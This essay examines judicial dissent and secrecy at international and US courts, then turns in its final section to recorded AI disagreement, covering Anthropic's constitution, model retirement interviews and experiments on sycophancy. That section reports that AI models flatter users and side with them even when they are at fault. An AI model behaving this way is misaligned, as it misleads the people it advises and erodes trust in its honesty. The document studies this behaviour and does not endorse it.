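Despite their results, Naurin and Stiansen do not recommend such a ban for human rights courts. They concede that holding back dissent makes a court less transparent, which may damage its legitimacy. Outsiders could no longer see how each judge decided, and majorities would have less reason to answer objections. Dissents can also help correct the law. Justice Ginsburg dissented when the US Supreme Court held that Lilly Ledbetter had sued too late over years of unequal pay, and Congress changed the law within two years.

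The study also cannot show what would happen under a ban. It compares split and unanimous judgments in courts where judges are free to dissent, and a unanimous judgment may carry weight there because readers know that nobody objected. If dissents were secret, readers could not tell unanimous judgments from those that barely passed. As with the independent adviser in the earlier example, a judge's agreement can make a decision more believable only if outsiders know about it. A ban might therefore speed up compliance with judgments that would have been split and slow compliance with unanimous ones.

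Naurin extends the dilemma to any committee or board whose authority rests on expertise. Outsiders are harder to convince when experts disagree, but the experts may need a challenge from within to find the best answer.

### Why a court cannot have everything

A judge who dissents also takes a personal risk if governments decide whether she keeps her job. The legal scholar Jeffrey Dunoff and the political scientist Mark Pollack studied this at four international courts, where they interviewed 13 serving and six former judges. They concluded in 2017 that a court can maximise at most two of three things:

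- **Independence:** judges are free to decide on the facts and the law.
- **Accountability:** governments can refuse to reappoint a judge.
- **Transparency:** outsiders can see how each judge voted, usually through signed opinions.

They call this the judicial trilemma. A government can punish a judge for a vote only if it knows how she voted and has some power over her future. Her risk from a vote that the government dislikes is roughly

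$$\text{risk} = q \times r$$

where $q$ is the probability that the government identifies her vote and $r$ is the probability that she then loses her seat because of it. A court can protect its judges by making either number close to zero. If it publishes every vote and also lets governments decide on reappointment, both are high.

| Court | Term of office | What outsiders see of individual positions | What the court gives up |
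|---|---|---|---|
| Court of Justice of the European Union | 6 years, renewable | Nothing | Transparency |
| European Court of Human Rights, 1998–2010 | 6 years, renewable | Signed opinions | Some independence |
| European Court of Human Rights, since 2010 | 9 years, not renewable | Signed opinions | Accountability |
| WTO Appellate Body, as of 2017 | 4 years, renewable once | Rare, unsigned opinions | Transparency |

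Dunoff and Pollack argue that combining renewable terms with published votes exposes judges to pressure from governments, and that courts have had to find ways to deal with it. They do not claim that judges in this position necessarily give in.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on EU law, protects its judges through secrecy. It issues a single judgment without publishing dissents or a vote count. The negotiators who designed the Court in the early 1950s chose this secrecy deliberately. The Belgian delegate, Fernand Muûls, warned that short renewable terms would make judges dependent on ministers, but he failed to secure a longer term. The Dutch delegation raised the possibility of publishing dissents, and the other negotiators rejected it. Maurice Lagrange, who drafted the Court's statute, recalled that the French then proposed the post of Advocate-General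 as a kind of compensation. The Advocate-General gives a public, non-binding opinion before the judges decide. Readers can compare the judgment with this named lawyer's independent view, but they cannot tell which judges shared it.

The legal scholar Joseph Weiler called the reappointment of these judges "an ongoing scandal". He argued that governments should end reappointment and that the Court could then publish dissents. The Court said in 1995 that it would not object to longer, non-renewable terms.

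The European Court of Human Rights eventually took the route Weiler recommended, but it first went through a period with the riskiest combination, signed dissents and renewable terms. Its judges have always been able to sign dissents. They originally served renewable nine-year terms, which a reform cut to six years in 1998. Rudolf Bernhardt had warned in 1995 that governments might refuse to renominate judges whose rulings they disliked. In 1997 the Bulgarian judge, Gotchev, joined a unanimous ruling that Bulgaria had violated the rights of Andrei Lukanov, a former prime minister. Bulgaria did not renominate him the following year. The timing does not prove that the ruling was the reason, but any judge could see the danger. Gotchev had not dissented, but the unanimous ruling revealed his position as clearly as a signed opinion would have.

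Since 2010 the Strasbourg judges have served a single nine-year term. All seven judges whom Dunoff and Pollack interviewed supported the change, though several noted that younger judges may still want jobs at home afterwards. Helen Keller, then a judge at the Court, and Severin Meier describe another danger in *Independence and Impartiality in the Judicial Trilemma* (2017). A judge's home state can prosecute her for matters unrelated to her work when she returns on a private visit, and a government could use this power to intimidate her. Some former judges had already come under pressure over their work on the Court. Keller and Meier want stronger immunity, with exceptions for prosecutions that are clearly not political. In the formula, ending reappointment greatly reduced $r$ but did not bring it to zero.

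### How the United States blocked a reappointment without seeing a vote

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body heard appeals in trade disputes between governments. Three of its seven members decided each appeal. Members very rarely wrote separate opinions, which had to be unsigned. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, although these practices should have protected members from government pressure.

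The American government linked its decision to four reports by panels on which Chang had sat, holding him responsible for what each panel's three members had produced together. It could not know from the reports what he had argued in private, or whether he had given way to his two colleagues to keep a report unanimous. If one member of a three-person panel had secretly opposed the panel's ruling, a government that punished a member at random would have a one in three chance of punishing the member who agreed with the government. The government also could not safely infer a member's position from questions at the hearing. A former member told Dunoff and Pollack that members prepared questions together and then divided them up.

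Jennifer Hillman, a former member of the Appellate Body, describes her experience of the earlier American pressure in *Independence at the Top of the Triangle* (2017). When her reappointment came up in 2011, the trade press reported that US officials thought she had not dissented aggressively enough in cases about American measures against imports, and that they hoped her successor would defend US interests more boldly. Hillman replies that she had sat on only one case that directly challenged such a measure, a tariff on Chinese tyres, and that the Appellate Body had upheld the tariff.

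Her case raises the concern that governments may encourage dissent, whereas the usual worry is that they punish it. If the reports were accurate, a member who wanted another term had a reason to dissent whenever the majority ruled against the United States. Like Stephen Miran's votes for lower interest rates, a series of such dissents would have looked bold to anyone who did not know what the government wanted.

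Hillman accepts the trilemma's main lesson but thinks Dunoff and Pollack measure accountability too simply, by whether a judge can be reappointed, without settling whom the judge answers to. Appellate Body judges depended on every WTO member for reappointment, and a judge who depends on many states about equally has less reason to favour one of them. But each state could block a reappointment alone, so a judge who wanted to be sure of keeping the post had to avoid upsetting the state most willing to do so. By Hillman's account, only the United States had acted in a way that might threaten judges' independence, and its objection was enough to block a reappointment.

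Hillman also doubts that all judges want a second term equally. A member with a four-year term has barely mastered the job when it ends, whereas someone who has served nine years may be ready to leave. She recommends longer single terms and other ways for governments to object to rulings, such as adopting a binding interpretation of the disputed rule, so that they can correct a decision without threatening the judge who made it.

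### Protecting the institution

Secrecy may also protect a court's authority, a purpose that the trilemma leaves out. Gleider Hernández, a critic who once clerked at the International Court of Justice, argues that courts keep their deliberations private partly for this reason, and not only to protect the jobs of individual judges. Some judges similarly told Dunoff and Pollack that unanimity strengthened their court's legitimacy.

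France supports Hernández's point. Members of its Constitutional Council serve a single nine-year term, so they have no reappointment to lose by signing dissents, yet the Council publishes none. This is consistent with the trilemma, under which a court can achieve at most two of the three values, but the trilemma cannot explain the choice. A wish to protect the court's authority could explain it, and so could legal tradition, since French lawyers have long expected a court to state what the law is without individual opinions.

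According to *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack*, Hernández and several other respondents also objected to the choice of three abstract values. Hernández thought these values drew attention away from each court's politics, such as European integration at the Court of Justice and trade liberalisation at the WTO. A government that opposes a court's whole purpose may attack it whatever its rules on judges' terms and votes. The United States objected to the Appellate Body's decisions, so a better design might only have changed how the United States expressed its complaints.

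### Publishing the view without the name

Dunoff and Pollack consider a court transparent only if outsiders can tell who held which view. Hillman thinks this is the wrong standard. She would consider a court transparent if it regularly published unsigned dissents, because an argument should be judged on its merits, whoever wrote it.

An unsigned dissent can test the majority's reasoning as well as a signed one, because readers can still judge the objection and the majority has the same reason to answer it. But as with unattributed central bank votes, withholding the name protects the dissenter and also means that the dissent cannot show that a particular judge is independent.

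Unsigned dissents also protect dissenters less on very small panels, which is where the Appellate Body used them. If one of three judges dissents without signing, a government may be able to guess which one from the judges' nationalities or past writing. Guessing would be much harder among the 17 judges of the Grand Chamber.

The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, once let its judges choose whether to reveal how they voted. In 1960 it decided a case about a maritime safety committee by nine votes to five, but only two of the five dissenters identified themselves. In 1978 it changed its rules so that judgments name the judges on each side. Its judges still serve renewable terms, so the change left them more exposed to pressure. They already had reason to worry after the strong backlash against the Court's Australian president, Percy Spender, who in 1966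 cast the deciding vote against Ethiopia and Liberia in their case over South African rule in South West Africa. He did not seek re-election as a result, and other states rejected the candidate Australia nominated in his place.

### Using the record to look for bias

Named votes also let outsiders check whether judges favour their own governments. The political scientist Erik Voeten used them to study the European Court of Human Rights and found in 2008 that its judges were more likely to dissent from a ruling against a state if that state had appointed them.

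The European court is well suited to this test because the judge from the accused state hears the same evidence as her colleagues from other countries. If she sides with the state more often than they do, the difficulty of the cases cannot explain the difference. Comparing her votes on her own country with her votes on others can show whether she is lenient towards governments in general or only towards her own.

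The averages in Naurin and Stiansen's data suggest the same tendency. On average, 2.8% of all judges on a panel dissented in the state's favour, compared with 2.4% of the judges from other countries. On a panel of seven, this implies that the judge from the state concerned dissented in its favour about 5% of the time, roughly twice as often as each of her colleagues. She did not do so in about 95% of the judgments, even though all of them had gone against her country. This is evidence of some favouritism, but also of a great deal of independence.

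A judge can favour her own country without obeying its government. For Keller and Meier, independence means freedom from improper outside influence, while impartiality also requires a judge to set aside her own biases. They regard full impartiality as an ideal nobody reaches, because a judge's upbringing and legal training shape what seems reasonable to her. A judge who grew up with her country's laws may sincerely find them easier to defend than her colleagues do. She may also know facts about the country that they have missed. Her dissents in its favour would look the same as those of a judge trying to keep her job.

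The end of reappointment in 2010 can help separate the two explanations. The gap between judges and their colleagues should have narrowed afterwards if judges favoured their governments mainly to win another term, and stayed about the same if the cause was a shared legal outlook. An unchanged gap would be harder to interpret than a narrower one, because judges might still have favoured their governments in the hope of a job at home.

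Votes against a judge's own country are clearer evidence of independence. In 1952 Arnold McNair, the British judge at the International Court of Justice, agreed that the Court had no power to hear Britain's claim against Iran over the nationalisation of its oil industry. In 2004 the American judge, Thomas Buergenthal, joined the majority against the United States in a case brought by Mexico. Both judges showed their independence by agreeing with their colleagues rather than by dissenting, and outsiders could see this only because the Court published their votes.

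## Dissents in the US courts of appeals as warnings to higher courts

Other judges can take up a case from a US court of appeals and reverse the decision, so an outvoted judge can do more than try to persuade the public. Those judges have far too many cases to check each one closely, and a dissent can show them which ones to examine. A majority that expects a dissent may also change its ruling to avoid one.

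### How a case gets a second look

After a three-judge panel decides a case, the losing side can ask the full court of that region, or circuit, to rehear it "en banc". Any judge of the circuit can also suggest this, but a majority of the active judges must agree, and they seldom do. Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec (2016), in *Signaling and Counter-Signaling in the Judicial Hierarchy*, put the rate of en banc rehearing at about 1% of published panel decisions between 1986 and 2002. The losing side can also petition the Supreme Court, which chooses its cases and takes only a tiny fraction of the petitions it receives.

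The Supreme Court picks cases mostly to settle or change the law. Full circuits spend more of their effort correcting panels' technical mistakes or rulings that most of the circuit's judges would not have made. When a dissenting judge accuses the majority of misapplying settled law, the dissent should therefore matter more to the full circuit than to the Supreme Court.

Political scientists compare higher courts' oversight of lower courts to a fire alarm. A supervisor can patrol for misconduct or wait for somebody to report it, and courts have to wait because they can rule only on cases that people bring to them. An appeal by the losing side is one alarm, but losers appeal so often that a higher court learns little from it. A dissent, by contrast, comes from a judge who has studied the case and usually has nothing to gain from the outcome.

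### When a higher court should believe a dissent

The same three researchers, Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, had earlier modeled such alarms in *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy* (2014), which describes a panel with a two-judge majority and a third judge who might dissent. If the cases are about police searches, for example, each search has a place on a scale of intrusiveness from 0 to 1, and each judge has a threshold above which she would rule a search unlawful. In the paper's numerical example, the threshold is 0 for the majority, 0.8 for the higher court and 0.9 for the third judge, so the majority and the higher court disagree about every search between 0 and 0.8. The further a search lies from a judge's threshold, the more she minds a ruling she thinks is wrong.

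The case then proceeds in four steps:

1. The panel judges learn the facts, and the majority rules the search lawful or unlawful.
2. The third judge decides whether to dissent, which costs her time and goodwill.
3. The higher court's judges see the ruling and any dissent, but not how intrusive the search was. They know how much of their time a review would take, which the panel can only guess.
4. If they review the case, they learn the facts and reverse any ruling they disagree with. A reversal embarrasses the majority, and possibly the third judge as well, since she sits on the same court.

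The third judge dissents if

$$(w - x - s)(q_D - q_N) > c$$

where $w$ is her threshold, $x$ is how intrusive the search was, $s$ is her share of the embarrassment and $c$ is the cost of dissenting. The first bracket is what she gains from a reversal. The second is how much her dissent raises the chance of a review, from $q_N$ to $q_D$.

The judge in the minority never dissents from a ruling that the higher court would uphold, because dissenting would burden her and change nothing. When she does dissent, the higher court can therefore trust that it would reverse the ruling, even though she is biased against the majority. This works because the higher court can check the facts before it reverses a ruling.

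A dissent alone doesn't show how bad the ruling was. It gives the higher court a good reason to spend time on a review if the judge dissents only from the worst rulings, but a weaker one if the judge also dissents over small departures from the law.

The majority compares the ruling it wants with the risk of losing it. If the chance of review is $q$ and the embarrassment of reversal is $r$, a majority with threshold $m$ follows the higher court whenever

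$$x < m + r\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With $r$ at 0.8, the majority gives way on searches up to 0.20 if the chance of review is 20%, and up to 0.45 if it is 36%. If only a dissent would raise the chance to 36%, the majority gives way on searches between 0.20 and 0.45 to avoid one. The third judge then has nothing to object to, and the public record shows a unanimous decision.

The table shows the model's results for these values, assuming that searches are spread evenly along the scale and that the third judge shares none of the embarrassment. Only the cost of dissenting varies. The last column covers unanimous rulings that a search was unlawful.

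| Cost of dissenting | Disputed cases in which the majority follows the higher court | Chance of review after a dissent | Chance of review if unanimous | Unanimous rulings that the higher court would uphold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 27% | – | 22% | 26% |
| 0.11 | 55% | 36% | 11% | 36% |
| 0 | 35% | 26% | 0% | 100% |

When the cost of dissent is too high, nobody dissents and the third judge has no effect. At a cost of 0.11, the threat of dissent doubles the share of disputed cases in which the majority follows the higher court, to 55%, with almost no actual dissents. The majority still defies the higher court in the other 45%, because it cares enough about those cases to gamble that the higher court will be too busy to review them. In an earlier model, from Kastellec's *Panel Composition and Judicial Compliance on the US Courts of Appeals* (2007), the threat of dissent could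 sometimes secure complete obedience.

The majority behaves worse when dissenting is no burden to the third judge than when it is a moderate one. With no burden, she dissents from every ruling the higher court would reverse, however minor the disagreement. The higher court then responds to fewer of her dissents, so the majority takes more risks. Beim and colleagues find that even a judge who shares all the higher court's preferences, and considers the time its reviews take, will dissent too often. This is because she decides after the majority has ruled, when holding back can no longer strengthen the threat of her dissent.

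However, unanimity is most informative when dissenting places no burden on a judge. If the third judge would dissent from any ruling that the higher court would reverse, her agreement means that the higher court would uphold this one. An institution that wants its majorities to behave well might therefore prefer dissent to be somewhat burdensome, though an outsider who wants to rely on unanimous decisions would want no burden at all.

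The Supreme Court pays close attention to the solicitor general, the government's chief advocate before it. Beim and colleagues think this is partly because rare warnings carry more weight. The solicitor general asks the Court to take far fewer cases than appeal judges dissent from. The solicitor general's office also has unusually skilled lawyers, so rarity may explain only part of its success.

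The model leaves out a good deal. In it, the law is clear and everyone knows what the higher court wants, so a dissenter has only the facts to report. The majority has only two possible rulings, whereas real judges can soften an opinion to win over a colleague. The dissenter cares only about getting the ruling reversed, while many judges dissent to put their view of the law on record.

### Which dissents lead to a rehearing

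To test the model, Beim and colleagues collected 5,589 panel decisions from 1986 to 2002. The collection included nearly all the decisions that a full circuit had agreed to rehear (792) and a random sample of the rest, weighted to restore the true proportions. They estimated each judge's politics from those of the president or home-state senators behind the judge's appointment.

The researchers called a decision "suspicious" if it leaned the way the full circuit would expect from a biased panel, such as a liberal ruling by a panel more liberal than the circuit. The potential whistleblower on such a panel was its most conservative member. For suspicious decisions, they estimated these chances of a rehearing:

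| Distance between the panel's politics and the full circuit's | Unanimous | Whistleblower dissented |
|---|---|---|
| As far apart as possible | 5% | 51% |
| Further apart than about three-quarters of cases | 0.7% | 11% |
| Almost none | 0.3% | 4% |

The 51% estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from 28% to 71%, but a dissent clearly matters most when the full circuit already has reason to distrust the panel.

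The model also predicts that a dissent is most persuasive when it comes from a judge who usually sides with the majority. If a fairly liberal judge objects to a liberal ruling, something is probably badly wrong with it. Governor Cook's vote for a higher interest rate was informative for a similar reason. Consistent with this prediction, dissents were estimated to lead to a rehearing 17% of the time when the dissenter's politics matched the majority's, but only 3% when they were as different as possible. As the model also implies, the dissenter's politics made no difference to the chance of a rehearing when the panel's decision was not suspicious.

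Other predictions fit the data less well. In the model, a full circuit that takes up a case because of a dissent always reverses, but real circuits sometimes upheld the panel. They reversed 68% of all the decisions they reheard. They did reverse suspicious decisions more often after a whistleblower's dissent than after a unanimous vote. But the model also predicts that a potential whistleblower's silence is more reassuring the further her politics are from the majority's, and among unanimous decisions that were reheard, her politics did not significantly affect the chance of reversal.

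Much of the link between dissent and rehearing is also unrelated to whistleblowing. Dissents by judges who did not fit the whistleblower's role multiplied the odds of a rehearing by about twelve. A third of the reheard decisions were not suspicious, so under the model the circuits had no reason to look at them. Dissents probably also mark difficult or important cases, which judges would want to rehear anyway.

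Beim and colleagues argue that this cannot explain all their results, because circuits assign judges to panels at random. Cases that draw a moderate judge should be no harder, on average, than cases that draw an extreme one. But judges still choose which cases to dissent from. If moderates dissent only from the worst rulings, the losing side's petition might have been enough to win a rehearing without the dissent. The full circuits' choices fit the model, but the results don't show how many rehearings happened only because a judge dissented.

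### What a dissent costs the judge

Federal judges serve for life, so unlike many international judges they don't risk losing reappointment when they dissent. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) identifies two other reasons not to dissent. Judges have to write the majority opinions assigned to them, so a dissent is extra work, and appeals judges already wrote an average of 54 signed opinions each in 2008. A dissent can also cause ill will, because the majority has to answer it, and a colleague who resents the work or the criticism may be harder to persuade next time.

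The extra work is reflected in the length of opinions. In 1,025 published appeal decisions from 1989 to 1991, majority opinions averaged 4,733 words when there was a dissent and 3,354 when there was none, a difference of 41%. The gap stayed at about 1,380 words after the researchers allowed for the circuit, its caseload, the subject and whether the panel had reversed the trial court. Donald repeats an incorrect figure of 20% from the paper's introduction, which is close to the paper's result of 19% for Supreme Court cases with one dissenting opinion.

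The usual benefits of dissenting are small compared with these drawbacks. In the sample, later Supreme Court opinions cited a lone Supreme Court dissent 0.24 times on average, compared with 7.81 times for the majority opinion it opposed. Appeals court judges' dissents also get few citations. They make Supreme Court review more likely, but the chance remains very small.

Epstein and colleagues argue that these burdens produce "dissent aversion", a reluctance to dissent even when a judge disagrees with the majority. This reluctance is a personal version of the unanimity norm. As Epstein and colleagues predicted, dissents were less common in circuits with heavier caseloads and in circuits with fewer judges, where the same people work together more often.

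They also found dissents in about 62% of Supreme Court cases but only 8% of published appeals court decisions. A bench of nine has more chances to disagree than a panel of three, but they calculate that this only roughly doubles the dissent rate. They attribute much of the remaining gap to greater dissent aversion on the courts of appeals.

That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the Supreme Court selects contentious cases. In the paper's simplest model, each judge on a bench of $n$ favours one side with probability $p$, and the chance of a dissent is

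$$P = a\,[1 - p^n - (1-p)^n]$$

where $a$ is the share of disagreements that judges are willing to publish. Suppose that judges publish every one, so that $a$ is 1. If $p$ is 0.973 in ordinary appeals and 0.90 in the Supreme Court, dissents appear in about 8% and 61% of cases, almost exactly the observed rates. A modest difference in how hard the cases are could therefore produce the whole gap. Comparing published appeal opinions with Supreme Court cases, as the researchers did, removes only part of that difference.

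Vote changes within the Supreme Court are more direct evidence of pressure to agree. In a study that Epstein and colleagues cite, at least one justice switched sides between the private vote and the published opinion in 36.6% of cases from 1969 to 1985. Most switches were towards the majority. Justice Byron White abandoned a minority position 22.5% of the time but left the majority only 3.3% of the time. Some of these changes must have resulted from honest persuasion, since a well-written majority opinion can change a colleague's mind.

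### Does a potential dissenter change the ruling?

To test whether majorities fear dissents, researchers have compared panels that include a judge appointed by the other party with panels that do not, since evidence that dissents lead to rehearings does not show such fear. Cross and Tiller questioned the assumption that lower courts routinely obey the Supreme Court's doctrines in *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998). They found that appeal judges voted differently depending on their colleagues' preferences, and proposed that a judge of the other party acts as a whistleblower who can expose a majority that ignores the law.

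Other researchers have repeatedly confirmed that the makeup of a panel affects its votes, but whistleblowing is only one possible reason. In 2007 Kastellec wrote that no study had systematically found a whistleblowing effect. Dissent aversion can produce a similar pattern without any threat of review. In one of Epstein and colleagues' examples, a judge appointed by a Democrat would choose the conservative outcome 30% of the time on her own. She sits in a circuit with ten Republican appointees and one other Democratic appointee. If she never dissents, she votes for the conservative outcome 63% of the time. A majority may also give way to a lone colleague who feels strongly, hoping she will return the favour.

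The largest later test went against Cross and Tiller. *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics* (Barnett, Boyd and Walker, 2018) examined more than 1,600 appeal cases over eleven years involving *Chevron* deference. This doctrine told judges to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, until the Supreme Court abandoned it in 2024. The study found that the doctrine strongly restrained partisan voting. But mixed panels were no more likely than one-party panels to apply it, according to Law & Liberty's *The Federalist Society's Chevron Deference Dilemma*, and the mix made no difference to how often agencies won.

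Despite this result, whistleblowing may still work in the cases the model applies to, where the higher court can easily tell who was right. In *Chevron* cases, a dissenter would struggle to prove that the majority had broken the rule, because whether a law is ambiguous and whether a reading of it is reasonable are matters of judgment. Still, these cases give little support to the idea that one potential dissenter is enough to make a panel follow the rule.

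The legal scholar Pauline Kim also rejected the whistleblowing account in a 2008 study. She found that panels' votes depended on how their politics compared with the full circuit's. Linkous and Tiller, in *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine*, replied that she had neglected the role of legal doctrine in judges' deliberations and strategy. They disagree with Kim about why a panel gives way, but her results still fit the broader idea that panels take account of judges who could overrule them.

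Two other studies support that broader idea. Hinkle's *Strategic Anticipation of En Banc Review in the U.S. Courts of Appeals* examined published search-and-seizure decisions from 1953 to 2010 and found that panels were less likely to limit or criticise a precedent when the full circuit was politically closer to it. Beim and Kastellec's *The Interplay of Ideological Diversity, Dissents, and Discretionary Review* (2014) found that in death penalty cases, political diversity on a panel, and with it the potential for dissent, significantly influenced the judges' decisions. The evidence that panels anticipate review is therefore fairly good, but it is mixed on whether they do so because a particular colleague might dissent.

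### How to read a unanimous ruling

If the threat of dissent works, counting dissents understates its influence, because the most effective threats never lead to a recorded dissent. But judges also decide not to dissent when they find it too burdensome, and the two kinds of unanimity look the same in the record.

A hypothetical example from Epstein and colleagues shows how much disagreement could go unrecorded. A circuit has five Republican and seven Democratic appointees, who disagree in 40% of the cases they hear on mixed panels, and outvoted judges publish a quarter of their disagreements. About 8% of decisions then have a dissent, as in the real data, and about a quarter of the unanimous ones hide a disagreement. If the judges disagreed half as often and published half of their disagreements, only about 9% of unanimous decisions would hide one, but the dissent rate would be the same,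 so an outsider could not use it alone to distinguish the two circuits.

Unanimity is better evidence of agreement when a dissent could have had an effect. Judges rarely dissent from unpublished decisions, which could not be cited as precedent in most circuits at the time of the research, so unanimity in those decisions is weak evidence of what each judge thought. It is stronger evidence in a published decision by a panel whose politics were far from those of its full circuit. A dissent there could have raised the chance of a rehearing from about 5% to about 51%, which gave a judge who disagreed strongly a good reason to write one.

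Knowing who was on the panel also helps, though party is only a rough guide. In the 1989–91 sample, 8.6% of decisions by mixed panels had a dissent, compared with 6.5% for panels whose judges were all appointed by presidents of the same party, a difference small enough to be chance. Judges appointed by the same party evidently disagree quite often, so a one-party panel's unanimity is still somewhat informative.

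In the model, even the most informative unanimous ruling shows only that the higher court would agree with it. A majority that gives up its own view of a search to avoid reversal has become less independent. Its ruling is more likely to be right only if the higher court is a better judge of searches than the panel.

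## What AI developers and experiments have recorded of AI disagreement

An outvoted judge can choose to publish a dissent, but an AI system's disagreement usually reaches the public only if someone asks for its opinion and publishes the answer. Anthropic, which trains the Claude language models, asks them for their opinions and publishes their answers.

### Claude as a co-author of its own rules

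Anthropic publishes a "constitution" describing the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors, but the credit does not specify which passages came from them or whether any model objected to a passage. The constitution also commits Anthropic to seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it.

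Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write training material, according to the company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*. A model that has learned from one version will probably approve of the next, so its agreement would not be very informative. An objection would be more informative, for the same reason that a full circuit takes notice when a judge dissents from colleagues she usually agrees with.

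*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, proposes that Anthropic always consult the latest Claude Opus model and Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's lead authors, about changes to the document. Anthropic would have to announce when it overrode either of them, so outsiders would learn about the objections it rejected, including any it would prefer not to publish.

An anonymous website asked a panel of AI models for their own criticism of Anthropic's constitution. *Council Session 18* (2026) records a critical response from 28 models, two days after Anthropic published the document. But the models had read only a 500-word summary of the 29,000-word text. When the site gave them the full text, they reached substantially different conclusions, and the site marked the first session void.

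Another review there, *25 AI Models Review Claude's Constitution*, reports that several models expressed concern that the constitution gave AI no way to take part in its own governance. According to a note added later, the panel had missed the sentence crediting Claude models as contributors. The site is a weak source, but its mistakes show how much a model's recorded disagreement can depend on what the questioner gave it to read.

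### Interviews with models before retirement

Anthropic also interviews models before it withdraws them from general use. It reports that Claude Sonnet 3.6, in a pilot interview, was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked the company to standardise the interviews and give more help to users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a trial support page. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the company also promised to preserve the interview transcripts, though outsiders can check a summary of an interview only if they can read its transcript.

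Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* quotes the model describing itself as "at peace with my own retirement". When interviewers asked about its preferences, it expressed interest in sharing its writing outside conversations with users. They suggested a blog, and it agreed.

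Anthropic interviewed Opus 3 about its retirement and chose which quotations to publish, but did not count agreements or disagreements. The published answers contain no objection to the retirement itself. Opus 3 got a newsletter as a result of the interview, but the interviewers suggested it. Anthropic reviews each newsletter essay before posting it and says it has a high bar for vetoing one. Readers would not know about a veto unless the company told them.

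Anthropic concedes that a model's answers in an interview can be biased by the context, by the model's confidence that the interview is legitimate and by its trust in the company. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that critics find it increasingly hard to tell philosophical caution from marketing. Whatever Anthropic's motives, a model's disagreement is harder to read as a sign of independence than a judge's, because a government can end a judge's career, but a developer can also change how its next model is inclined to answer.

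### How selection weakens an objection

A numerical example shows why it matters who picks the objections. Suppose an outsider thinks a model is equally likely to be independent or compliant. Suppose also that an independent model objects to 25% of its developer's decisions, while a compliant one objects to 5% by accident, because language models' answers vary between attempts.

If the outsider chooses one decision in advance and the model objects to it, the probability that the model is independent rises from 0.50 to 0.83. Now suppose that the developer asks about 50 decisions and publishes a single objection. An independent model would almost certainly have supplied one. A compliant model would have done so 92% of the time, because the chance of no accidental objection in 50 attempts is only

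$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

The published objection therefore raises the probability of independence only to 0.52. The developer could restore most of the lost information by also publishing how often the model objected, since an independent model would object about 12 times in 50 and a compliant model would object two or three times.

The wording of the question can also make recorded disagreement uninformative. If a developer asks a model what it would change about a document, a compliant model will suggest changes because the developer asked for them. Outsiders therefore learn nothing about the model's independence from its criticism, even if the developer publishes every answer.

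### Do people trust an AI that disagrees with them?

An outsider who reasons this way should trust an AI adviser more if it sometimes objects without prompting. The people it advises seem to react the opposite way. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter users too much.

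In the first two experiments, participants imagined that they had written a Reddit post about a quarrel in which the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either defended the writer or sided with the readers. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with OpenAI's GPT-4o over eight rounds of live chat. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the model's instructions in their preprint of the same title. One version of the model had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as the opposite.

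The table shows how many points higher participants rated the adviser that agreed with them. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the last scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Trust in its ability | Trust in its integrity | Would use it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel | 804 | +0.47 | +0.61 | +0.83 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as from an AI or a human | 801 | +0.68 | +0.68 | +0.96 |
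| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +0.43 | +0.45 | +0.61 |

All these differences were statistically significant, and in the first and third experiments they amounted to 6–9% more trust. The integrity scale included items on whether the adviser was truthful and genuine, which come closer to measuring independence than anything in the court experiments. Participants evidently took agreement as a sign of honesty. According to the preprint, they also described the agreeing AI as objective or unbiased about as often as the disagreeing one.

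Participants trusted the adviser somewhat less when it disagreed, but they still listened to it. When they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had heard disagreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had heard agreement. In the second experiment, participants rated the same replies 1.09 points higher for integrity when they thought a human had written them, a larger gap than the one between agreement and disagreement.

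These experiments are a poor guide to how an outsider would react to a disagreement record, a published log of an AI adviser's agreements and disagreements. Every participant was, or imagined being, the person the AI was judging. A shareholder reading that an AI had objected to a board's plan would not have the same reason to take offence. Participants also saw only one exchange, so they could not notice that an adviser always agreed. The disagreeing AI in the live chat was instructed to oppose users whatever they had done, so it was no more independent than the agreeing one. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version for comparison because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

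The results suggest why a developer might train a model to agree too readily. If users rate agreement more highly and return for it, a company that trains on their ratings will tend to get a more compliant model. In the same research, 11 models sided with the writer in an average of 51% of 2,000 forum posts whose top-voted verdict was that the writer was at fault. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, so the figure may not hold for newer ones.

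### AI devil's advocates in group decisions

A group can also assign someone to argue against a decision it is about to make. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that people often do this badly because they struggle to argue for positions they do not hold. It also reports that Chiang and colleagues gave the role to a language model in groups predicting risks, and that this improved decisions under the right conditions.

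Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested a broader kind of help on 414 people in 138 groups of three. Each group chatted online to choose the best of three job candidates. Every member had some information the other two lacked, and each member's own information pointed to a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by pooling what they knew.

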